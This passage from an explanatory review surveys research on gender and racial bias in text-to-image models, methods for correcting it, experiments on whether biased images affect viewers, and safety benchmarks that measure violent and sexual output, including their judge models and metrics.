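| All four | 29.4% | 93.7% |

Google's system showed women almost every time, while OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 showed men most of the time. Women made up 61.5 percent of the images from both systems combined, but that figure is not representative of either one. Prompt wording also mattered far more than it did in Girrbach and colleagues' audit of open-weight models. GPT Image 1.5 would have appeared to favour women if it had been tested only with "someone".

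Balestri also used DeepFace to label gender, but labelling errors could hardly explain a gap of 64 points between the two systems. The more important limitation is that the prompts mention no job or activity, since a system that draws a woman for "a person" might still draw a man for "an engineer". Google and OpenAI have since replaced these models. Outsiders can't tell whether the original defaults came from the training data, later tuning or prompt rewriting.

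### Race and non-binary people

The two systems had opposite gender defaults but nearly the same racial default. DeepFace classified 95.9 percent of the people in Gemini's images and 96.9 percent of those in GPT Image's as white. It classified no one in Gemini's 1,600 images as Black. The people in Gemini's images had somewhat darker skin on average, but Balestri notes that the blush and warm make-up on many of the women may explain part of this difference.

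Stable Diffusion XL has a weaker racial default. For *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024) generated 10,000 images from the prompt "a photo of a person". Of the people shown, 65 percent were men. By race, 47 percent were White, 33 percent Black and 3 percent Asian. Women and men were equally common in a sample of almost 89,000 faces from LAION-5B, the web collection behind the model, so the team concluded that the training data can't fully explain the model's bias. However, they picked the sample by searching captions for words that included "woman" and "man", so their comparison has the mismatch between captions and prompts that Seshadri and colleagues identified.

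Racial stereotypes were stronger when the prompt described someone. Most of the people generated for "criminal" and "poor" were Black, and none of those generated for "terrorist" were White. "Beautiful" produced mostly women, and "intelligent" produced mostly men. AlDahoul and colleagues also compared faces within each race and found that Middle Eastern faces were the most alike and White faces the least. All the Middle Eastern men in a sample the team inspected had beards, so a more even racial mix would not have made the men within that group look less alike.

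Researchers know less about how these systems depict non-binary people. Balestri cites work by Ghosh and Caliskan, who compared Stable Diffusion's pictures of "a person" with its pictures of people of specified genders and nationalities. The pictures of "a person" most resembled those of light-skinned Western men and least resembled those of non-binary people and people from outside the West. Girrbach and colleagues checked whether their filter had discarded non-binary people as figures of unclear gender. In the discarded images they inspected, they found blurred, hidden or very small figures, infants and isolated body parts, but no people who looked non-binary.

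Transgender people are even harder to study in this way. A transgender woman may look like any other woman, so a classifier would add her to the count of women. A head count can therefore show how a system responds when a prompt mentions transgender people, but not how often they appear in pictures made from neutral prompts.

### Prompts in other languages

Unlike English, many languages have grammatical gender, so a user who writes in German or Spanish may signal a gender without intending to. Friedrich and colleagues (2024) studied nine languages and found that masculine job titles, such as the German "der Arzt" (doctor), produced male faces in more than 80 percent of cases. German also has a feminine form, "die Ärztin", so "der Arzt" could reasonably count as a request for a man.

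Saeed, Raza and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Content*, avoided this problem by choosing nouns with no counterpart of the other gender. They also chose nouns whose grammatical gender conflicts with the stereotype. For example, "une sentinelle" is a feminine French noun for a guard, and "der Wildfang" is a masculine German noun for a tomboy. The team used 40 nouns in each of five languages and compared them with translations into English and Chinese, which lack grammatical gender. DALL-E 3, Ideogram v3 and Flux 1.1 Pro generated 28,800 images in total.

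Masculine nouns had a large effect, producing 73 percent men on average, compared with 22 percent for their English translations. Feminine nouns produced 38 percent women. The paper's summary gives 28 percent for their English translations, but its detailed results average about 35 percent, which makes the effect only 3 points.

Saeed and colleagues suggest that the effect of feminine nouns looks small because developers have already worked to reduce bias in English. Another possibility is that switching from English itself increases the number of men. Chinese prompts produced more men than English ones for both sets of nouns, even though Chinese has no grammatical gender. Such a shift would inflate the apparent effect of masculine nouns and hide some of the effect of feminine ones. Compared with Chinese, masculine nouns raised the male share by about 41 percentage points and feminine nouns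 raised the female share by 18, so grammar seems to have an effect in both directions, but a stronger one towards men.

### Men work and women pose

When a user asks for a picture of a female firefighter, current models nearly always produce one. In *Strike a POSE Auditing and Undoing Gender Depiction Bias in Text-to-Image Generation*, Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) studied what the woman in such a picture is doing. They use the term "depiction bias" for a difference in how a model shows women and men when the prompt specifies their gender.

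The team tested Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 3.5, FLUX.1 and the smaller open-weight model PixArt-Σ on 20 occupations, ranging from electrician (2.9 percent of US workers are women) to hairdresser (92.1 percent). For each occupation, the models made pairs of pictures from prompts that differed only in the word "man" or "woman". Both pictures in each pair started from the same random noise, so any difference between them came from that word.

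A vision-language model then described each person's activity, gaze, posture, clothes and objects, under instructions not to mention gender, race or age. Software turned the descriptions into a fixed list of more than 500 visual details, and the vision-language model checked every picture against the list. For each detail, the team calculated

gap = share of the women with the detail − share of the men with the detail

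role-specific gap = gap with an occupation − gap without one

If 60 percent of the female chefs and 90 percent of the male chefs are cooking, the gap is −0.3. If nobody cooks in plain portraits of women and men, the gap without an occupation is zero, so the difference appears only when the prompt names the job.

In all four models, women were less likely than men to be performing a task or looking down at their work, and more likely to be idle or posing for the camera. Men more often had the tools of the job, such as a hose, a mop or a judge's gavel. These differences in activity did not appear in plain portraits, and they tended to be larger in occupations with fewer women. The models also made women look younger than men in 79 of the 80 combinations of model and occupation. The average age gap ranged from 1.8 to 9.1 years, depending on the model.

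"Men work and women pose" describes only a tendency, since many of the generated women were working. The measured size of the tendency depends on the software used to describe the pictures. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, women were performing a task less often than men by 6 percentage points according to Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, but by 19 points according to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. The direction of the gaps is more certain than their size, because both programs gave the same direction for every major gap.

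Chakraborty and colleagues cite a study by Sun and colleagues in which DALL-E 2 drew women smiling with their heads tilted down. They also report that Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel (2026) confirmed the pattern on three commercial platforms. Wan and Chang found that models asked to show a man and a woman in one picture tended to give the man the more powerful role.

### Correcting the gender balance

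A company can change who appears in its pictures by rewriting prompts, without retraining its image model. Hammad and Sowah (2025), in *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models*, observed this in DALL-E 3, which returned its rewritten prompts along with the images. It expanded "A Doctor" into a long description of a South Asian woman with a stethoscope in a well-lit clinic. When the researchers added an instruction not to modify the prompt, DALL-E 3 rewrote it anyway, this time describing a Middle Eastern man in his 40s.

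They generated 50 images for each of 30 occupations with DALL-E 3, Meta's Emu, and Stability AI's Stable Diffusion XL and Stable Cascade. DALL-E 3 showed more women than men in 28 of the 30. The table gives the percentage of women for three occupations.

| Prompt | DALL-E 3 | Emu | Stable Diffusion XL | Stable Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEO | 78% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Surgeon | 82% | 18% | 2% | 0% |
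| Scientist | 76% | 32% | 4% | 0% |

With only 50 images per occupation, these figures could be off by ten points or more, but that would not change the pattern. Prompt rewriting probably explains the pattern. If the software had written "woman" in half the prompts and the images had matched the prompts, about half the surgeons would have been women. A share of 82 percent suggests that the software specified women far more often than men. Hammad and Sowah also cite an Australian study of DALL-E 3 that found only 29.7 percent women in medical images. They suspect that OpenAI changed the system between the two studies.

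As a result, DALL-E 3's pictures matched the real workforce less closely. In a survey that Hammad and Sowah cite, 5.8 percent of airline pilots were women, compared with 73 percent of the pilots in DALL-E 3's pictures. Whether this is a fault depends on the standard. The 73 percent figure is far from both the workforce figure and an equal split, but it could appeal to someone who wants to show girls that they can become pilots.

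Google had a more public failure in February 2024, when Gemini generated pictures of Black men as Nazis. After a severe backlash, Google suspended Gemini's generation of images of people. Hammad and Sowah describe the episode as an overdone attempt at inclusion. Showing a varied group of people is reasonable for the prompt "a doctor", which could mean any doctor. The same variety makes a picture of German soldiers in the 1940s inaccurate, because that request refers to a particular group. A correction therefore has to depend on what the user asks for.

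Developers with access to the model can change its output more directly. AlDahoul and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion XL into 12 versions, one for each combination of six racial groups and two genders. Their software picks a version at random for each picture, so users can set the proportions they want. For a set of occupations and personal traits, the standard deviation of the gender percentages fell from 40.3 to 2.7. The correction also worked for words the team had not used in training.

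Fair Diffusion, by Friedrich and colleagues (2023), needs no extra training. It adds a term to the guidance formula that steers each denoising step. In simplified form:

guided prediction = s(prompt) + w · [s(prompt) − s(no prompt)] + g · [s("female person") − s("male person")]

The first two terms are ordinary guidance, with the same s and w as before, and g sets the strength of the correction. A positive g pushes the picture towards a woman and a negative g towards a man. If the software chooses the sign at random for each image, the images split roughly evenly between women and men.

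An even split can still hide differences in what women and men are shown doing. If a system makes ten pictures of firefighters, with five men handling hoses and five women smiling at the camera, the female share is 0.5. Prompt rewriting could easily produce this result, because it replaces "a firefighter" with "a female firefighter" or "a male firefighter", and Chakraborty and colleagues found that women pose more often with prompts of this kind. The fine-tuned versions of Stable Diffusion XL may have the same weakness, since their training pictures came from the original model. AlDahoul and colleagues used close-up headshots, which would hardly show differences in activity.

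Chakraborty and colleagues tried to remove these differences with a method called Early Attribute Marginalization, or EAM. It relies on the fact that diffusion models settle a picture's layout early. In three of the four models, the difference in layout between the man's and the woman's picture reached 80 percent of its final size after 11 or 12 percent of the steps. In PixArt-Σ it took 25 percent. For a request such as "a woman working as a chef", EAM uses

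early steps: ½ · [s("a man working as a chef") + s("a woman working as a chef")]

later steps: s("a woman working as a chef")

The average favours layouts that are plausible for either gender, such as a person bent over a stove. The later steps then draw a woman in that position. When the team instead used one gender's prompt for the early steps and then switched to the other's, three of the models showed the requested gender in only 50 to 81 percent of images, because the figure was already too fully formed when the prompt changed.

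The table compares several corrections across the models the team tested them on. The role-specific gap covers activity, gaze, posture, framing and objects, with its original size set at 100 percent.

| Method | Role-specific gap remaining | Images with the requested gender |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 100% | 97–100% |
| Extra instruction in the prompt | 82–86% | 97–100% |
| Fair Diffusion | 71–129% | 95–99% |
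| One gender's prompt first, then the requested one | 55–63% | 76–82% |
| EAM | 28–42% | 95–100% |

Fair Diffusion's poor result came from an adapted version of the method. The original was designed to change who appears in images, and Chakraborty and colleagues adapted it by supplying the stereotyped details that their audit had found. On Stable Diffusion 2.0, the adapted version overcorrected some details, reversing the stereotype. The total size of the gaps grew to 129 percent of the original, but a score that lets positive and negative gaps cancel out made the result look almost perfect.

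EAM closed the gap partly by showing men working less often. The share of women performing a task rose by 3.4 to 10.2 points, depending on the model, while the share of men doing so fell by 2.2 to 5.8 points. EAM had less effect on details that form late in image generation. The age gap shrank by only 29 to 40 percent, and women wore jewellery slightly more often than before. The method requires about 20 percent more computation and control over the denoising steps, so users can't apply it to a closed system. It also has no obvious equivalent in OpenAI's newer models, which build images piece by piece.

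### Do biased images change viewers' attitudes?

Sim and colleagues ran three experiments with a total of 1,881 US participants to find out whether generated images affect viewers. Participants believed they were testing a new image generator. Most of them viewed four pictures for each of 12 occupations, six associated with men and six with women. Depending on the group, the pictures matched the stereotype, showed equal numbers of women and men, or reversed the stereotype completely. A comparison group saw only objects, such as books and telephones.

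Everyone then took an implicit association test, in which they sorted words into categories as fast as they could, with two categories sharing each key. People who associate brilliance with men tend to be faster when words such as "he" and "genius" share a key. The table gives the results as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. A positive number means the group that saw the occupation pictures had less implicit bias than the comparison group.

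| Experiment | Pictures | Comparison group | Effect (d) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All stereotyped | Objects | 0.05 | No |
| 1 | Three in four stereotyped | Objects | 0.13 | No |
| 1 | Equal numbers | Objects | −0.07 | No |
| 1 | Stereotype reversed | Objects | 0.29 | Yes |
| 2 | Stereotype reversed | Objects | 0.13 | No |
| 2 | Stereotype reversed | No pictures | 0.21 | Yes, narrowly |
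| 3 | Equal numbers | Objects | −0.08 | No |
| 3 | Stereotype reversed | Objects | −0.08 | No |

Stereotyped pictures did not increase implicit bias. The confidence interval for the fully stereotyped pictures includes an increase of up to about 0.16 standard deviations, so a small harmful effect remains possible. Sim and colleagues point out that participants already had a fairly strong bias and that one brief session may not be enough to increase it.

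The evidence that reversed stereotypes reduce bias is weak. The effect shrank from the first experiment to the second and disappeared in the third. The three comparisons with the group that saw objects average about 0.11, with a 95 percent confidence interval that would just include zero. In the first two experiments, the pictures had no effect on participants' stated beliefs about gender and brilliance. More frequent users of image generators expressed more sexist views, but this correlation doesn't show that the images were responsible.

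In one experiment, AlDahoul and colleagues got clearer results by asking participants to estimate what percentage of people in an occupation, such as accountant, are men in the US. Participants first saw six generated pictures of people in that occupation. Those who saw six men gave higher estimates than people who had seen no pictures, and those who saw three men and three women gave lower ones. Telling participants that an artist, rather than AI, had made the pictures made no significant difference.

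These results are compatible with those of Sim and colleagues. A person who has just seen pictures of six male accountants may treat them as information about accountants and raise their estimate of the share who are men, without any change in a long-held association between men and brilliance. AlDahoul and colleagues asked for the estimate right after showing the pictures, so their experiment doesn't show how long the effect lasts.

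Research on ordinary web images suggests that longer exposure may increase gender bias. *Online images amplify gender bias* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024) compared people who had spent time with online images, people who had read text, and a control group. The image group scored 0.11 higher than the control group on a test of implicit bias, but did not differ significantly from the text group. Guilbeault and colleagues call the result suggestive. Sim and colleagues cite an experiment by Vlasceanu and Amodio in which people who saw more stereotyped search results favoured men more in hiring decisions. Neither study followed people using an image generator for months, as many now do.

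Viewers rarely want the reversed stereotypes that did best in the first experiment. When Sim and colleagues asked participants in their third experiment to choose a policy for image generators, 44 percent wanted pictures to reflect the real numbers of women and men in each occupation, and 32 percent wanted equal numbers. Only 4 percent wanted pictures to show more women than there really are in order to reduce inequality. *Users prefer generative AI to reflect real over idealized gender proportions* reports a similar result from a separate survey of a representative US sample. DALL-E 3's female pilots and Stable Diffusion's male scientists both depart from the real proportions that these users prefer.

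## How often do models produce violent or sexual images?

Open-weight models often produce violent or sexual images when a prompt asks for them. The exact share depends heavily on the prompts, so a single percentage means little unless the prompts are known. Researchers compare models using safety benchmarks, which give every model the same prompts. *InGuard* (2026) notes that some sets of prompts lead to harmful images more reliably than others. One set, Six-CD, keeps a prompt only if at least four of five generated images are unsafe. Most sets contain only risky prompts, so they can't be used to measure how often harmless prompts produce unsafe images.

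### How a safety benchmark works

A benchmark starts with a list of harm categories, often based on the usage policies of companies such as OpenAI and Midjourney. Its makers collect or write prompts for each category and generate one or more images per prompt. People or a judge model then label each image as harmful or harmless. The main result is the unsafe rate:

unsafe rate = harmful images / all images

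Some papers give a safety rate instead, which is one minus the unsafe rate. Others count prompts rather than images. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) defines both versions for N prompts with K images each, where b is 1 for a harmful image and 0 for a harmless one:

rate per image = (1/NK) Σᵢ Σₖ bᵢₖ

rate per prompt = (1/N) Σᵢ maxₖ bᵢₖ

The second formula counts a prompt as unsafe if any of its images is harmful. If 100 prompts each give one harmful image out of five, the unsafe rate is 20 percent per image and 100 percent per prompt.

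The gap is usually smaller in practice, because some prompts produce unsafe images nearly every time and others almost never do. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) reports a rate of 56 percent for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo on violent prompts, and 75 percent on a second score that appears to count a prompt if any of five images is violent. The rate also rose when models used fewer denoising steps, so a model's settings affect the violence in its images as well as gender.

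### Where the prompts come from

The first widely used benchmarks took their prompts from Lexica, a website that collects generated images and their prompts. Inappropriate Image Prompts, or I2P (Schramowski and colleagues, 2023), contains about 4,700 prompts in seven categories. Unsafe Diffusion (Qu and colleagues, 2023) contains 434 prompts covering pornography, violence, disturbing content and hate. HEIM, an evaluation of 26 models, reused I2P for its toxicity test, according to *T2ISafety* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a much larger benchmark.

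*T2I-RiskyPrompt* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested several prompt sets with the same procedure and measured the share of generated images that were risky.

| Prompt set | Origin of the prompts | Number of prompts | Risky images |
|---|---|---|---|
| I2P | Lexica users | 4,703 | 32% |
| Unsafe Diffusion | Lexica users | 434 | 46% |
| T2ISafety | Public collections, mostly of users' prompts | about 70,000 | 51% |
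| T2I-RiskyPrompt | Older sets and new prompts, reworded by GPT-4o | 6,432 | 74% |

Zhang and colleagues treat a low share as a defect. They argue that many older prompts are so unclear that a harmful image is partly an accident. That criticism is fair if the goal is to find out whether a model will carry out a harmful request. But real users also write unclear prompts, and those who don't want harmful images would worry about getting them by accident. I2P is closer to that case, although its prompts are far from a random sample of what people type.

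*Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (2025) tested two models on 671 I2P prompts and found unsafe rates of 43.7 percent for DeepSeek's Janus-Pro-7B and 39.9 percent for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. Janus-Pro's rate for sexual content was 74 percent, much higher than Stable Diffusion's, but Stable Diffusion did slightly worse on hate, harassment, self-harm and shocking images.

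### T2ISafety and its judge model

Li and colleagues divided the field into three domains, 12 tasks and 44 categories. The toxicity domain covers sexual content, violence, hate, humiliation, illegal activity and disturbing content. Privacy covers public figures, identity documents and intellectual property, and fairness covers gender, age and race.

The team gathered prompts from five public collections and removed duplicates and meaningless text. Three language models sorted the rest into categories, and the team kept a label only if all three agreed. In a random sample, these labels matched human labels about 94 percent of the time. The test uses 2,669 of the roughly 70,000 remaining prompts, including 297 for violence and 297 for sexual content.

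The benchmark also includes about 68,000 labelled images, some generated and some from existing photo collections. Two people labelled each image, and a third joined in when they disagreed. If an image contained several kinds of harm, it got only the label for the most prominent one.

Li and colleagues used most of these images to train ImageGuard, the judge model that labels new images in the benchmark. They started from an existing vision-language model and added attention layers that connect the words of the instructions to regions of the image. They also added a training objective like CLIP's. To measure the result they used the F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of flagged images that really are harmful:

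F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The original model scored 0.551. Training on the labelled images raised this to 0.840, and the added layers and objective raised it to 0.860, so nearly all of the improvement came from the human labels.

On the team's own toxicity test, ImageGuard scored 0.779 and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.470. The test favored ImageGuard, because models had to name the right category of harm as well as detect it, and ImageGuard had been trained on those categories. Its lead was smaller on three outside datasets, where it scored 0.68 to 0.70 and GPT-4o scored 0.52 to 0.63.

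The table gives the results for 12 models. The last two columns show how unevenly the people in the images are split between groups, calculated as 1 − H / log n, where H is the entropy and n is the number of groups. A score of 0 means the groups have equal shares, and 1 means everyone belongs to the same group.

| Model | Unsafe rate, sexual prompts | Unsafe rate, violence prompts | Gender imbalance | Racial imbalance |
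|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 61% | 45% | 0.01 | 0.34 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 72% | 45% | 0.00 | 0.29 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 45% | 50% | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 22% | 18% | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| SDXL-Turbo | 50% | 53% | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| SDXL-Lightning | 41% | 39% | 0.02 | 0.77 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 29% | 56% | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Kandinsky 2.2 | 18% | 55% | 0.29 | 0.49 |
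| Kandinsky 3 | 56% | 46% | 0.14 | 0.54 |
| Playground 2.5 | 17% | 54% | 0.03 | 0.58 |
| PixArt-α | 4% | 62% | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| HunyuanDiT | 12% | 58% | 0.34 | 0.75 |

The models differed much more on sexual content than on violence. Violence rates were between 39 and 62 percent for every model except Stable Diffusion XL, while rates for sexual content ranged from 4 to 72 percent. From Stable Diffusion 1.5 to Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, the rate for sexual content fell by more than half, but the rate for violence rose.

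Small differences in this table are not very reliable, because the paper is inconsistent. It gives Stable Diffusion 1.5 a violence rate of 45 percent in one place and 57 percent in another. The text also describes PixArt-α as prone to sexual content, which contradicts its 4 percent rate. The 4 percent rate is probably more accurate than the description, since PixArt-α also had by far the lowest rate for explicit pornography in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

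The gender scores look surprisingly good. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium is almost balanced, yet it was one of the four versions in *Newer Is Not Fairer* that drew 82 to 99 percent of scientists as men. The prompts probably explain much of the difference. Li and colleagues used traits, appearance, activities and diseases, as in "a person who is attractive", but not occupations. If they pooled the images from all these prompts, imbalances toward men and toward women would have cancelled out. HunyuanDiT's score of 0.34 corresponds to a split of about 83 to 17 but doesn't show which gender was in the majority.

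### T2I-RiskyPrompt

Zhang and colleagues built their benchmark, which appeared at the 2026 AAAI conference, to get more reliable prompts. It has 14 subcategories in six categories: pornography, violence, disturbing content, illegal activity, copyright infringement and politically sensitive content.

The team started with 12,251 prompts. GPT-4o reworded them for clarity, and software removed those that were too similar to others. GPT-4o then proposed categories, which people checked. The team then generated images with Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX and removed every prompt whose images lacked the intended content. For the remaining 6,432 prompts, annotators recorded which visible elements made the images risky.

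These notes simplify the judge model's task by describing the risky element, so the judge only has to check whether the image contains it rather than decide whether the image is harmful in general. A small model with 3 billion parameters reached 91.8 percent accuracy this way. However, the judge may pass an image that is harmful in a way the description doesn't mention.

The team generated two images per prompt and counted the prompt if either image was risky. The table shows the share of prompts counted for three of the subcategories.

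| Model | Explicit pornography | Weapons and conflicts | Bloody content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 98% | 85% | 68% |
| PixArt-α | 21% | 93% | 91% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 71% | 83% | 82% |
| FLUX | 96% | 94% | 86% |
| CogView4 | 76% | 95% | 88% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 83% | 95% | 93% |
| Janus-Pro | 97% | 97% | 87% |
| HiDream | 78% | 97% | 95% |

Stable Diffusion XL had a violence rate of 18 percent in T2ISafety and over 80 percent here. Counting a prompt when either of its two images is risky explains only part of the gap. Even if every counted prompt had produced only one risky image, the rate per image would be about 41 percent. The rest of the gap comes from differences in the prompts and the judge, so neither figure is a general violence rate for the model.

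Zhang and colleagues conclude that more capable models carry greater risks because they are better at following complicated instructions. Across all 14 subcategories, the average rate was 79 percent for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 92 percent for Stable Diffusion 3. The selection of prompts inflates the second figure, since every prompt had already worked in a trial with Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX. But CogView4 and HiDream, which were not used to choose the prompts, still averaged 88 and 90 percent, so the conclusion probably holds for requests like these. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) also found in *UniSAFE* that better image generators had higher unsafe rates (correlation 0.53), but they compared only four models.

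The team also concludes that developers work hardest on preventing pornography and neglect other harms. That description fits PixArt-α well, but not FLUX and Janus-Pro, which produced explicit pornography in response to nearly every prompt for it.

### What counts as violence?

The benchmarks define violence differently. T2ISafety includes self-harm, along with physical harm, abuse, torture and bloody content, whereas I2P has a separate category for self-harm. T2I-RiskyPrompt includes weapons and conflicts, so a picture of armed soldiers could count as violent even if nobody in it is hurt.

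Whether an image that is violent in the ordinary sense is also harmful depends on who sees it and why, and a judge model given only the image has no information about either. Li and colleagues illustrate their procedure with the violence prompt "Man punching in side view", which could describe an assault or a sports photograph. Newspapers print photographs of boxers even when they are bleeding. A picture of a robber pointing a gun at a shopkeeper is threatening, although nobody is injured. A photograph of bodies in a bombed street is gorier than either, but it may be important war reporting.

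The definition of "unsafe" can greatly change the measured rate of unsafe images. Suppose a model makes 100 battle scenes, of which 20 show gore, 50 show weapons but no injuries, and 30 show neither. The unsafe rate is 20 percent if only gore counts and 70 percent if weapons count too. A filter built on the broader definition would block 50 more pictures.

A prompt about one kind of harm may also produce an image of another. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) turned news captions into unsafe prompts and found that self-harm prompts produced unsafe images 34.5 percent of the time. Most of these images showed graphic violence.

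What counts as sexual content is also unclear, and T2I-RiskyPrompt has a separate subcategory for borderline pornography. Still, ImageGuard's F1 score against human labels was 0.93 for sexual content and 0.74 for violence, which suggests that nudity is easier to recognise consistently than violence.

Human raters also disagree with each other. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) collects ratings of generated images from people in different demographic groups, and reports more disagreement about explicit content among Latinx raters. Raters answered separate questions about harm to themselves and harm to others, since someone may not feel harmed by an image but expect it to hurt someone else. T2ISafety reduces such disagreements to a single label by majority vote among two or three annotators.

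### Judge errors and severity

Most published rates depend on software. *No Safe Dose* (2026) stresses that its unsafe rates come from four automated classifiers. If u is the true unsafe rate, a judge will on average measure

measured rate = u × recall + (1 − u) × false positive rate

A judge with a recall of 75 percent and a false positive rate of 10 percent would measure a true rate of 60 percent as 49 percent, and a true rate of 10 percent as 16.5 percent. Such errors make good and bad models look more alike.

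A judge's false positives matter most for innocent prompts, where harmful images should be rare. A judge with a false positive rate of 1 percent would flag about 1 percent of the images from a model that never produced a harmful one. When a measured rate is that low, people need to check the flagged images.

Older results are especially uncertain because I2P and HEIM relied on CLIP-based classifiers. Li and colleagues compared CLIP and ImageGuard with human labels on images from HunyuanDiT, a model whose images they had left out of ImageGuard's training data. For toxicity, Cohen's kappa was 0.17 for CLIP and 0.66 for ImageGuard, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

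ImageGuard does much worse on kinds of harm outside its categories. *FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 500 generated images that are harmful because of what people can do with them, such as forged records and diagrams of dangerous procedures. ImageGuard caught 20.4 percent of them.

A judge that only labels images harmful or not harmful doesn't measure severity, even if every label is correct. A bloody nose and a dismembered body would each add one harmful image to the count. *InGuard* points out that existing benchmarks record how often a prompt leads to harm but not how severe the harm is. Two models with unsafe rates of 30 percent could therefore produce images that differ greatly in severity.

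UniSAFE uses three judge models to grade the severity of each result from 0 to 3, where 0 is a refusal, 1 a harmless image, 2 a moderate risk and 3 a high risk. The average scores agreed closely with human ratings (correlation 0.96). But refusals pull the average down, so a system that refused half of all requests and produced moderate-risk images for the rest would average 1, the same as a system that always produced a harmless image.

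### Commercial systems in 2026

Few independent researchers have measured violent and sexual output from the commercial systems most people use. The two most useful studies date from early 2026, and both tested systems that now have newer versions.

In a January 2026 safety report on seven AI models, Ma, Wang and colleagues tested Google's Nano Banana Pro and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 on 315 explicitly toxic prompts from the T2ISafety benchmark. Each model refused about 21 percent of the prompts. In the detailed results, 52 percent of Nano Banana Pro's outcomes were safe, compared with 40 percent of Seedream's. The report's summary gives 60 and 48 percent instead, so Nano Banana Pro's lead is better established than the exact figures.

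The report counts a refusal as a safe outcome. If 52 percent of outcomes were safe and 21 percent were refusals, Nano Banana Pro produced a harmless image for only 31 percent of the prompts, and about 61 percent of the images it made were harmful. Counting refusals as safe is reasonable for these prompts, because a refusal protects the user from a harmful image. But the same rule would rate a system as fully safe if it refused everything, including harmless requests such as a doctor in an office.

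The highest unsafe rates were for disturbing content, at over 76 percent, and violence, at over 69 percent. However, some of the images counted as unsafe were fairly mild. In the published examples, Nano Banana Pro produced images of dangerous or unsettling scenes without graphic gore, and the judge still marked them as unsafe.

UniSAFE, from March, uses less explicit prompts. Each places one harmful element in an otherwise ordinary scene, because simple filters often catch blunt requests. For images generated from text alone, the unsafe rate was 26.4 percent for GPT-5, 44.0 percent for Gemini 2.5 (the original Nano Banana) and 73.1 percent for Qwen-Image, an open-weight model. GPT-5's average severity score was 0.78. A system that never refused would score at least 1, and GPT-5's severity score and unsafe rate together imply that it refused more than a third of the requests. Lee and colleagues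 found that GPT-5 and Gemini were weaker on violence than on sexual content, as were many open-weight models.

FVH-Bench, from October, tests 11 commercial systems for harmful documents and diagrams rather than gore or nudity. The systems refused an average of 2.45 percent of its prompts. Nano Banana Pro refused 2.5 percent and Seedream 4.5 refused 1.9 percent, far below the 21 percent that Ma and colleagues measured. Refusal rates, like unsafe rates, depend on the prompts used.

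The most recent figures for violent and sexual images come from a developer's own report, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026). It sorts the results of hostile prompts into safe images, blocked results, and harmful images that would have reached the user. The table compares the previous system with Sunburst, one of the two models in the new system.

| Category | System | Safe image | Blocked | Harmful image shown |
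|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | Images 2.0 | 10.4% | 87.6% | 2.07% |
| Sexual | Images 2.5 (Sunburst) | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Violence and gore | Images 2.0 | 81.6% | 16.5% | 1.93% |
| Violence and gore | Images 2.5 (Sunburst) | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% |

These rates are far lower than those in the independent tests. OpenAI measured the whole system with its filters on and judged the images by its own policy. The system nearly always blocked hostile sexual prompts, but it usually responded to hostile violent prompts with a picture that OpenAI considered safe. The model may have toned the violence down, or the policy may allow many violent scenes that ImageGuard would flag.

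The improvement over Images 2.0 is also uncertain. The percentages are consistent with a test of 193 sexual prompts and 311 violent ones, in which Sunburst let through one sexual image and two violent ones. With so few failures, the true failure rate for sexual prompts could be almost 3 percent. OpenAI notes that none of the differences in harmful images shown is statistically significant.

Earlier figures from OpenAI show how much the rate depends on whether images are counted before or after filtering. In the April tests of Images 2.0, 22.0 percent of the images made in standard mode broke the rules before filtering, compared with 6.7 percent in thinking mode, which more often turns a harmful request into a harmless picture. After filtering, the shares were 0.9 and 0.8 percent. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) switches the filters off to measure how the model itself behaves. This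 matters most for open-weight models because users can remove their filters. The rate after filtering is the relevant one for ChatGPT users.

OpenAI warns that its test prompts don't represent ordinary traffic, and neither system card gives a rate for ordinary requests. Such a rate would also cover harm amplification, in which an image is more sexual or violent than its prompt. Even a very low rate could affect many people, because users make 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's products. At a hypothetical rate of one harmful image in 10,000, that would be 400,000 harmful images a week.

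## Are women and men sexualised and shown in violence equally?

Several independent tests show that image models sexualise women more than men. The evidence on violence is much weaker. The main test found no difference between women and men, but it could easily have missed one. No published study seems to have recorded who is the attacker and who is the victim in generated pictures.

### How to measure harm amplification

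Someone who asks for a gory picture and gets one has received what they requested. But Stable Diffusion 2.1 also produced a picture spattered with blood for the prompt "Person venting frustration." Hao, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025), in *Harm Amplification in Text-to-Image Models*, call this harm amplification and define it formally. It occurs when

H(i) > H(t) + τ

Here H is a score for sexual or violent content, t is the prompt, i is the image and τ is a margin. The Google team lets developers set the margin because the right limit depends on the product and its users.

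The two scores are harder to compare than they appear in the formula, because different programs score the text and the images, and a 0.4 from one may not mean the same amount of violence as a 0.4 from the other. Hao and colleagues propose three methods, suited to developers with different resources.

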